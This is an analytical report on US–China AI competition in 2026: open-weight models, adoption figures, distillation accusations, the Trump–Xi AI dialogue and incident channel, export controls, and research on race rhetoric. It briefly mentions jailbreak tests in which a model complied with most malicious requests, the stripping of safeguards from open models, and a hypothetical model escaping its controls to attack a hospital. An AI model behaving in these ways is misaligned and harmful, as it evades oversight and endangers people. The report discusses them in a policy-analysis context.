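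In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest American open model by some margin. He judged that it and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection, had roughly halved the gap with China. Without them, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

A week later Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. It scored 55 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No open model had come so close to the top before. Newer closed American models have since passed it. Moonshot published its weights in early November, and it appears to be the best open-weight model as of December 2026, though Qwen has been the most widely used family.

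### What the measures count

Most adoption figures come from two American companies. Hugging Face hosts models for download, and OpenRouter passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose.

| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of all downloads on Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
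| Share of new models derived from an existing one | February 2026 | 70% | about 26% |
| Share of text handled by open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | at most 27.3% |

The figures for all downloads come from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, and the others come from Lambert and Brand or are calculated from their figures by subtraction. The two download counts differ more than they appear to. Lambert and Brand's totals imply that Chinese models received about 62 percent of new downloads in the year to March 2026, compared with 41 percent in the count of all downloads. Lambert and Brand track only prominent language models and assign each to the country where its developer has its headquarters, while Hugging Face also counts image generators and many other kinds of model. Hugging Face (2026) says that about half of all downloads over the years were of models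 from individuals or groups with no clear country.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a file, including repeated requests from software that fetches the same small model each time it runs a test. A bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one download. About three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the size range in which Qwen is strongest.

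*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported in November that China's industry ministry had given a much higher figure, more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. Even if Chinese models had gained 225 million downloads every month since March, a generous reading of Lambert and Brand's February data, the total would be only about three billion. The ministry may be counting other download sites and other kinds of model.

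Derived models are better evidence, because adapting a model takes effort. In *Two Loops*, USCC analyst Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models based on Qwen and argues that wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. But many of these models are trivial or spam, and companies rarely publish the versions they sell.

OpenRouter measures use directly, but only for its own customers, many of whom use it to compare prices. A large company that uses only Claude usually buys it from Anthropic or a cloud provider, so OpenRouter doesn't count that use. People's Daily Online reports that Chinese models handled 119 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November and had ranked first for 29 weeks. It also puts daily use within China at over 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times the daily average for Chinese models on OpenRouter that week.

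Spending data show nearly the opposite. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which handles expenses for American companies. In July 2026, 43.5 percent of businesses paid for Anthropic's models and 39.7 percent for OpenAI's. Only 6.1 percent of those spending on AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. But spending data understate the use of free models, because a company that runs Qwen on its own computers pays no model supplier.

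These figures can all be right, because Chinese models lead among developers who want a cheap model they can modify, while American laboratories lead among companies willing to pay.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones also depend on the test, because analysts usually take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. In April 2026 Chan put the lag at "several months or more". *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese founders put the gap caused by their lack of compute at about two years.

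None of the tests can include models that laboratories keep to themselves, so they may understate the American lead. A hacking test, however, could overstate it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights, so K3.1 Pro would look further behind on such a test than it is at ordinary programming.

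### The dispute over distillation

American laboratories say that Chinese companies kept up partly by copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google described similar campaigns, and the three American companies began sharing information to stop them.

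This is fairly detailed evidence of large-scale copying, although only Anthropic can see the records that connect the accounts to the three companies. It reveals far less about how much the copying helped. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, which is probably too many, the total would be 160 billion, about one percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. But a model learns far more per word from a strong model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages, so one percent could still matter a good deal.

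On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan told members that the campaigns were serious and that laboratories should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" China's progress. He said that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish. His view seems the more accurate one, because DeepSeek could not have learned R1's training method or V3's efficient design by asking Claude questions. But it does not follow that the Chinese models would be as close to American ones without the copying.

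The dispute intensified after K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the practice theft of intellectual property, and officials considered sanctions. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter asking the government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Axios that people should use good Chinese open models, and that learning from other AI was part of how intelligence develops. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs these models, while Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to them, though OpenAI also signed the letter.

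A 2026 commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu accused Washington of a double standard. It noted that the whole industry uses distillation, and argued that Americans treat it as a national security matter only when they suspect a Chinese company, and that the United States wants open models only if they are American. The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI had asked Washington in 2025 to protect its right to train on other people's copyrighted work. But it doesn't address the thousands of fraudulent accounts, which a company wouldn't need to distil its own models, or another company's with permission.

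Sun Zhanqing (2026), another Chinese commentator, was less indignant. He thought Washington was settling on a "dual-track" strategy, using closed models to stay ahead in capability and open ones to win developers and set standards.

### Whose model is it?

In August 2026 the American legal software company Harvey announced a model built by further training Kimi K3. Harvey said the model beat both K3 and the leading American models at complex legal work. If that is correct, the best AI for some American lawyers is partly Chinese, and it is unclear which country should get credit for the lead. DeepSeek has done the reverse, training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Lambert and Brand would count such a model as Chinese, because they classify models by who released them.

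Open weights weaken the claim that one country's gain is the other's loss. When Moonshot publishes a better model, American companies can use it the same day, and pay less than if Moonshot had kept it closed. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, nonetheless suggests that the United States may be losing its bet on frontier models to a cheaper, open alternative. She has a point about revenue and influence, which Americans don't get from using a Chinese model. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the ability to train the next one, which still takes chips and experienced researchers. That ability is probably the more meaningful thing to compare.

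The security arguments against relying on Chinese models vary in strength. The House committee's complaint that DeepSeek sent data to China applies to its app, but people can run the downloaded weights on their own servers without sending anything to China. Weak safeguards are a better reason for concern. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. But users can often remove the safeguards from any open model, including American ones. Hedlin therefore wants Washington to make safer American open models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage them.

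Nobody can yet inspect a model's billions of parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. This is a reasonable argument for keeping foreign models out of weapons and power stations, but a weaker one against using them for routine tasks such as sorting invoices.

Dependence is a more ordinary risk, and it affects users of American models too. Washington briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in 2026 on national security grounds. Beijing can't withdraw weights already downloaded, but it can stop companies from publishing new ones. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system, with basic models released freely, frontier models released after a security review, and the most sensitive kept in China. A company that builds its product on Kimi K3 can keep using it but has no assurance of getting its successor.

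## 2026: Race language and talks between Trump and Xi

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold talks about its dangers and to warn each other of serious incidents. Over the same months, Trump's officials kept calling AI a race that America had to win, and both governments moved to limit exports of the technology.

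### China and the data centre fight

At home, Trump aimed his warnings about China largely at people who wanted to restrict data centres or slow AI down, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). States had spent years offering tax breaks to attract data centres. By September their legislators were proposing restrictions at a record pace, because residents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed one of the toughest orders, which requires developers seeking a state permit to make legally binding commitments on matters such as energy costs and environmental protection. They also need local approval before state environmental officials will review their applications.

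On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an event held by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter", and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. Biden's senior officials had reportedly said nearly the same in private twenty months earlier.

Bessent's claim is about the whole country, so anyone who applies it to a permit for one building has to show that local rules reduce the total computing power Americans build. The rules might instead move a project to another county or make its developer pay more of the costs. Pennsylvania's order looks designed mainly to make developers pay more. Enough such rules could cause a real shortage, since developers already struggle to find electricity. But the United States began the year far ahead of China in building data centres, so it can probably take the time to settle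 who pays for new power lines.

Other officials used similar language over the summer. In June Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that in the contest for AI leadership "America is the superhero" and China the "supervillain". His remark appears in *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), an article that the Republican senator put on his website.

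If losing to China is the biggest risk, accidents and criminal misuse are smaller ones. Yet Bessent was also in charge of talking to China about accidents and misuse, and he spent a good part of the year doing so.

### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations also planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

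Bessent told CNBC during the visit that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. He said the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

By July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai that month. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and thought this would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

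Each side told its own public that the other had agreed to talk because it was losing. The partnerships are weak evidence for the Chinese version, because they show who is willing to work with China and reveal little about whose models are better. Bessent's version is better supported, since American models were ahead, but he offered no evidence that this was why Beijing agreed to talk. The protocol suggests that both sides had a simpler motive, since a gang with a very capable model could rob banks in either country, whichever one led the race.

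American experts expected little from the May meeting. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* found that it had produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* wrote about the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Chinese academics were more optimistic. Fudan CGAIG (2026), a research centre in Shanghai, thought the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

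### Washington in September

The two governments held their first AI talks under this Trump administration shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The talks took place during a round of trade negotiations in New York, the Chinese commerce ministry said, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

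This gave AI a place in meetings that senior officials already attended regularly. The Biden administration's single session in Geneva had not been part of any such series. But these officials dealt with each other mainly over tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt their talks on AI.

The leaders made the dialogue official during Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

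| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | risks and benefits of "SI" | risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| New communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's first report, uses the name. The "agreed" term therefore seems to be an American one that China did not loudly oppose.

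What officials call AI matters a little for the race narrative. If they call every chatbot superintelligence, a race for market share can sound like a race for permanent dominance.

### What the incident channel leaves open

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". He noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

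These gaps could matter in a crisis. If an American laboratory discovered that a model it was testing had escaped its controls and broken into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But the message would also reveal to a rival that the model exists and roughly what it can do. The laboratory would have to tell its own government first, and might not want to. When two countries believe they are in a race, such warnings are more valuable, but each country also has more reason to withhold them.

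The most detailed public proposal for closing the gaps came from the Chinese side. After the summit, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian set out what the November talks should do, in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said that people close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a shortage of time for the lack of detail in September. It wanted the two countries to:

- agree on what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control
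- settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one side fails to report
- let more countries have a say in AI governance

The second item would make a courtesy mandatory, and neither government seems likely to accept penalties for withholding information about its best laboratories. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could act before the federal government. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents to state officials, which makes the idea more plausible, but a state can't negotiate for the country.

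Analysts gave the September summit modest credit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. China called the AI dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the hard questions the leaders left unresolved.

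### Would guardrails cost America its lead?

The September agreement followed weeks of growing calls from well-known people in technology and politics for stricter AI rules. While agreeing to the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' November article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

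He had a point that rules adopted by only one country can reduce its lead. But that is a reason to ask China to run the same safety tests, since a delay on both sides leaves the gap unchanged, and the September dialogue gave him an opportunity to ask.

The harder problem is checking whether each country keeps to an agreement. American experts can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but only after its release, when nobody can recall it. Neither government can easily see what the other's laboratories keep private. Someone who thinks China would cheat can therefore reasonably oppose a joint slowdown, but that worry is not a reason to oppose looking for ways to detect cheating.

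Bessent went somewhat further than Trump in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Such an exchange would not bind either country, but testing before release was now on the agenda.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri called the September agreement a good first step. But an incident channel only works once something has gone wrong, so he thought the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He wrote that an idea in the United States stood in the way and had already become policy. He presumably meant "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for giving up oversight to stay ahead. Trump's remarks in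 September fit his complaint well.

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global AI rules, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

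The two positions partly overlap. Trump objected to global rules, and that objection does not cover a dialogue between two governments. Xi's principle is so general that Trump's own Treasury secretary had said much the same nine days earlier. The two sides disagree mainly about who should take part. China has wanted a world organisation for AI since 2025, and the Trump administration distrusts such bodies.

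After the trip, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the trip's main achievements.

Bessent described the leaders' agreement in different ways, so its scope is unclear. He once spoke of "any military decisions", which would seem to rule out a drone that picks its own targets, but at other times he spoke only of "major" military actions or operations, which would not. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the Pentagon has never banned autonomous weapons and Chinese officers have been interested in them for at least a decade. Caixin's headline on the meeting reported Xi as saying that both countries should keep AI under human control, and didn't mention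 the military. Even the narrower version would go beyond what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying.

The two governments have held at least one round of the dialogue, in New York in September. It is unclear whether they have held another. On 24 November, five days after the leaders' meeting, Caixin still described the next round as due that month, and by early December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

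### Export limits on both sides

During the talks, both governments continued to treat AI as something to keep from foreigners. The US, for example, briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The suspension wasn't aimed only at China, which suggests that some officials had begun to see the strongest models as too dangerous or too valuable to share with foreigners in general.

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October, three weeks after the Washington summit. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would control how companies deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them freely through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases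 or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

In 2017 the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in algorithms and high-end chips. The draft export controls suggest that Beijing now thinks it has technology worth protecting, which is in some tension with how China presents itself, as the country that shares its AI. But the exemptions are broad, and Beijing might have written much the same draft to strengthen its position in negotiations.

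On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not legally buy. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had also blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, and that one of them had links to Alibaba.

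A scandal at Nvidia probably affected the timing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended both earlier summits and was the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. He was out of the job for part of November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "a smear", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that secrets had leaked. Bessent played down differences he had voiced with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions in the wake of the scandal.

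Nvidia is still allowed to sell the H200 to China under licence, but Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind". His account supports the Chinese commentators who had predicted in July that curbs would push their companies towards self-sufficiency. It also supports the American officials who think the curbs hurt China, because relying on its own chips puts China at a large disadvantage if they are many years behind.

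### Closer, but to what?

The evidence that the race is real was stronger in 2026 than in any earlier year. Kimi K3 and its successor brought Chinese open-weight models close to the best American ones, and rapid progress made it harder to dismiss the prize as distant. It also made chip controls easier to defend, even by the reasoning of Brookings, which had argued in February that the case for them depended on superintelligence being near.

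A closer race is harder to win permanently, as Dan Wang argued in 2025. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" depends on one side being able to pull away. He didn't say how that could happen, and the claim that it can has the least evidence of any part of the narrative.

In November he also gave a more modest reason for staying ahead, saying that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A lead helps because defenders with a better model can find and repair flaws before attackers find them. It doesn't remove the danger, since anyone who has downloaded a weaker model can keep using it. Defenders would need only a steady advantage, not a final victory, and the repairs would also benefit Chinese hospitals.

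Some Chinese critics were uneasy about how their own side measured progress. In November Tony Chan, a mathematician and former president of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, warned in Caixin that China's AI sector should not fixate on model rankings or on simply getting round export sanctions. Kahl had made a similar complaint about Washington in January.

Both camps can find support for their views in the summits. Asked how the military agreement fitted with the race, Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", and he was right that rivals can agree on rules. The talks also survived the November chip curbs, so such measures don't automatically wreck diplomacy, as some critics of the controls had feared they would. Yet so far neither country has had to give up anything it wanted. An agreement to report accidents promptly, or to test models before release,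 would be the first to require either country to risk some of its lead.

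## What studies of race rhetoric have measured

Speeches and headlines can show who used the race narrative and how, but not how common it was. Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI is easy to find, but reporters had little reason to quote officials who discussed AI that month without mentioning China, so those officials are much harder to trace. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have tried to measure how common the narrative was, mostly with one of two methods.

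In content analysis, researchers write rules for recognising a frame, apply them to a large body of text and count the results. Other people can repeat the count, but its quality depends on the rules. In discourse analysis, researchers read fewer texts closely and interpret how each portrays events, including who acts, who is in danger and what the writer leaves out. They can notice when an article makes China sound menacing without using any word a computer would search for, but their results depend more on their own judgement and on which passages they choose.

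Neither method can show what race language causes. Suppose newspapers write about an AI race twice as often in the year Congress pays for new chip factories. The articles may have influenced Congress, the funding may have prompted the articles, or an announcement in Beijing may have prompted both. To tell which, researchers would need other evidence, such as an experiment in which people read different versions of the same article, or a detailed record of how officials reached a decision.

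### CSET's count of American news

The largest count comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank where several designers of the 2022 chip controls had worked. For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles that American news sources published from 2012 to 2020, and found that 125,567, or about 1.6 percent, mentioned AI. They then looked for four frames in those articles: competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

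| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles | Articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.36% | 728 | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 0.55% | 301 | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.53% | 337 | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.38% | 96 | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in only about one AI article in 74. More than 95 percent of the AI articles used none of the four. Many of these were financial reports or mentioned AI as a product feature.

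The number of articles framing AI as a competition grew about as fast as AI coverage in general. The 728 published in 2020 make up 43 percent of the nine-year total, but they were 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles. This implies that around 56,000 AI articles appeared in 2020, nearly half of all those published over the nine years. As a share of AI coverage, the competition frame peaked in 2015, declined and then levelled out. Americans in 2020 therefore came across far more articles about AI as a contest than they had five years earlier, although journalists writing about AI were no more inclined to describe it that way.

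### What the search caught and missed

The computer counted an article if a word or phrase from a list appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, a gap of only three or four words. The list included "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry", "superiority" and "strategic advantage". The rule would count "AI arms race" but miss "the rivalry between Washington and Beijing now extends to AI", where the two terms are too far apart. It would also count an essay called "AI Is Not an Arms Race", because it doesn't distinguish criticism of the race frame from acceptance of it.

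Imbrie and his colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles for any the search had missed, and found "only six" that arguably should have counted. At that rate, 2.4 percent, the search would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles in which it found no frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 in which it found one. The sample is small, so the real number could easily be half or twice the estimate.

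Human readers found the frame much more often. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes software trained to recognise the frame, using articles supplied by CSET and read by paid annotators. The annotators found competition language in 649 of 9,984 AI articles from LexisNexis, the same news database that CSET searched. This rate of 6.5 percent is nearly five times the rate in the computer search. Some of the difference may come from the choice of articles, and some from a looser definition. The paper's examples of the frame include a sentence about China outpacing other countries in 5G, which doesn't mention AI.

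The annotators' reliability is uncertain. When two of them read the same material, they agreed on 97 percent of articles and 87 percent of paragraphs. But the frame is rare, so two annotators would agree on most of the material just by leaving it unmarked. Annotators who each marked 7 percent of paragraphs at random would also agree about 87 percent of the time. If the published figures are simple percentages, the annotators agreed fairly well about which articles used the frame, but hardly better than chance about which paragraphs did. The two counts suggest that between 1 and 7 percent of American articles mentioning AI described it as a competition.

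### Companies in the competition frame

CSET defined the competition frame as a race between two or more actors, "such as governments or companies", so an article about Google and Amazon competing for customers counts the same as one about the US and China. In competition articles, AI companies made up 36 percent of organisation mentions, other companies 20 percent, US government bodies 17 percent and foreign governments only 1.4 percent. Google was the most frequently mentioned organisation, though Donald Trump was the most frequently mentioned person.

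Many of the articles weren't journalism either. Of the 1,702 articles, 509 (30 percent) came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which companies pay to distribute their announcements. A start-up's announcement that its AI gives customers a strategic advantage could satisfy the search rule. Another 17 percent came from four outlets for investors, Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Seeking Alpha and Investor's Business Daily. The frame was more common in ordinary newspapers than the overall average suggests. *The New York Times* used it in roughly 3 percent of its AI articles, compared with about 1 percent for PR Newswire.

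The CSET count can't show whether the US–China race narrative began before 2017, because it combines competition between companies with competition between countries. Most histories begin in that year, with China's AI plan and Putin's remark about ruling the world. The count seems to contradict them, since the competition frame was in use from 2012 and reached its highest share in 2015. But if ten of every thousand AI articles in one year were about rival companies and three about the United States and China, and four years later the numbers were four and nine, the total would be 13 in both years even though the main subject had changed from companies to countries. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that future researchers separate the two.

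The 2015 peak in the competition frame may also be partly due to the researchers' open letter against autonomous weapons, which came out that July and warned of a global arms race. News stories about the letter could count under both the competition frame and the killer robots frame, and both peaked that year. CSET links the killer robots peak to campaigners' publicity. If the letter also contributed to the competition peak, some of the race language in that peak came from people who were trying to prevent a race.

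### Who wanted readers to act

In a smaller study the year before, CSET researchers also sorted uses of the frame by purpose: explaining how things are, urging a change, or criticising the frame itself. They drew on more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*. Explanation was the most common purpose, but the other two were growing. The Americans most often associated with urging a change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon, and those from abroad came from the French and Russian governments. The Chinese government was not among them, though English-language articles would mostly leave out what Chinese officials tell a Chinese audience.

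CSET later combined its two studies to suggest that the frame spread from foreign policy publications, which took a harder line between 2012 and 2015, to general audiences. The evidence for a shift in foreign policy publications is thin. In Ghosh and Loustaunau's figures for the same three outlets, 86 percent of the AI articles came from Reuters, a general news agency. *Foreign Affairs* published 55 of the articles, and only one of those used the frame.

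### Coverage of Chinese technology

LexisNexis did not include *The Washington Post* or *The Wall Street Journal*, so CSET's count leaves out two of the newspapers that officials in Washington are most likely to read. Other researchers have covered them. Nguyen and Hekman compared 3,055 articles from *The Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* in 2022. A separate team examined 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology, including AI, 5G and cloud computing, in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The team says its study covers 2016 to 2023, but its yearly counts stop at 2020 and already total 2,106.

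Those researchers gave each report one of four labels: competition (48 percent), threat (25 percent), confrontation (22 percent) or cooperation (5 percent). *The Wall Street Journal* used the competition frame more (57 percent) than *The New York Times* did (39 percent). About two in five of the competition reports in the two newspapers were about companies competing for markets, a subject the *Journal* covered much more than the *Times* did.

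These percentages are far higher than CSET's 1.4 percent, but the two results are compatible. Every report in the newspaper study was about China, and the coders had no label for an article without a frame. They had to assign a frame even to a routine story about Huawei's sales, and competition was the closest fit.

The coverage was calmer than the labels suggest. The coders judged 75 percent of the reports neutral, 20 percent negative and 5 percent positive. In *The New York Times*, the negative share rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 31 percent in 2017, then fell to 22 percent by 2020. The negative share in *The Wall Street Journal* was lower and fell gradually after 2017. Coverage in these newspapers did not become steadily more negative while the phrase "AI Cold War" was spreading, although the differences between years are small enough to be due to chance.

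Using discourse analysis, the same team reached a harsher conclusion. It argued that both newspapers usually took the American government's side and applied a double standard, treating globalisation as progress when it helped American companies and as a security threat when it helped Chinese ones. The team explained the apparent conflict with its own figures by saying that neutral reports are also biased by what editors choose to cover. That is plausible, but the articles it analysed most closely were about phone software that secretly sent users' messages to China and about Chinese companies laying undersea cables. Close reading of a few articles on such alarming subjects can't show how typical they were.

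Other scholars have studied how this language affects people of Asian origin. They compare the fear of Chinese AI with American anxiety about Japanese cars in the 1980s. Amid that anxiety, two white men near Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death in 1982. The scholars see the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022 as a continuation of this pattern. These cases show that Americans have treated a group of people as suspects because of economic rivalry before, but they don't establish that talk of an AI race made them do so again, since the initiative covered research of every kind.

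### What governments wrote

Governments choose the race language in their official strategies with some care, so it differs from the race language in newspapers. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (2025), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarise an analysis they carried out with Daniel Lambach of 34 strategy papers from the United States, China and the European Union. Lambach and Diehl had argued in 2022 that AI does not fit the definition of an arms race.

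Schmid and her colleagues compared the governments' papers with what one would expect in an arms race. The governments alternated between seeing one side's gain as the other's loss, as in an arms race, and hoping that everyone could benefit. The papers described networks of companies, universities and agencies rather than the unified states expected in an arms race. The governments wanted economic growth and status as well as security. They seldom described AI as a weapon, though one Chinese document mentioned "killer bees". The researchers prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", which leaves room for cooperation. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a short account by PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group involved, adds that governments rarely take the opportunities for cooperation they have.

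In their summary, Schmid and colleagues quote strategy papers from 2017 to 2021. Officials in Washington worried much more about AGI after that, so the finding that governments seldom saw AI as "superintelligence" describes an earlier period.

Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, studied 81 official documents from the United States, China and the European Union, published between 2016 and mid-2023. They read each power's documents as a story with a setting, characters and a plot. In the American story, a leader faces a challenger and tries to win the AI race, or at least not lose it. In the Chinese story, AI is a historic opportunity for a country that must catch up with the leader and eventually overtake it, becoming a global AI superpower by 2030. In the European story, the EU would be satisfied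 to be one leader among several.

The Chinese documents dealt more with the economy and society than with the military. This may partly reflect what Beijing publishes, since a government can publish its civilian plans and keep its military ones secret. Even so, the finding makes it difficult to call the race an American invention, because Chinese officials did not need the word "race" to write about overtaking the leading country.

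Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found that the risk of confrontation was highest for chips, data and computing power. The three powers also competed hard for skilled people, but confrontation was less likely there, and in research they depended on one another. For technical standards, the documents mixed rivalry with selective cooperation. These findings have held up well. Washington and Beijing have since fought mainly over chips, while agreeing to talks about AI safety.

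Both groups concluded that status is one of the reasons governments want to lead in AI, as Diehl and Lambach had in 2022. Lambach worked on all three studies, so their findings are less independent than they appear.

### What witnesses told senators

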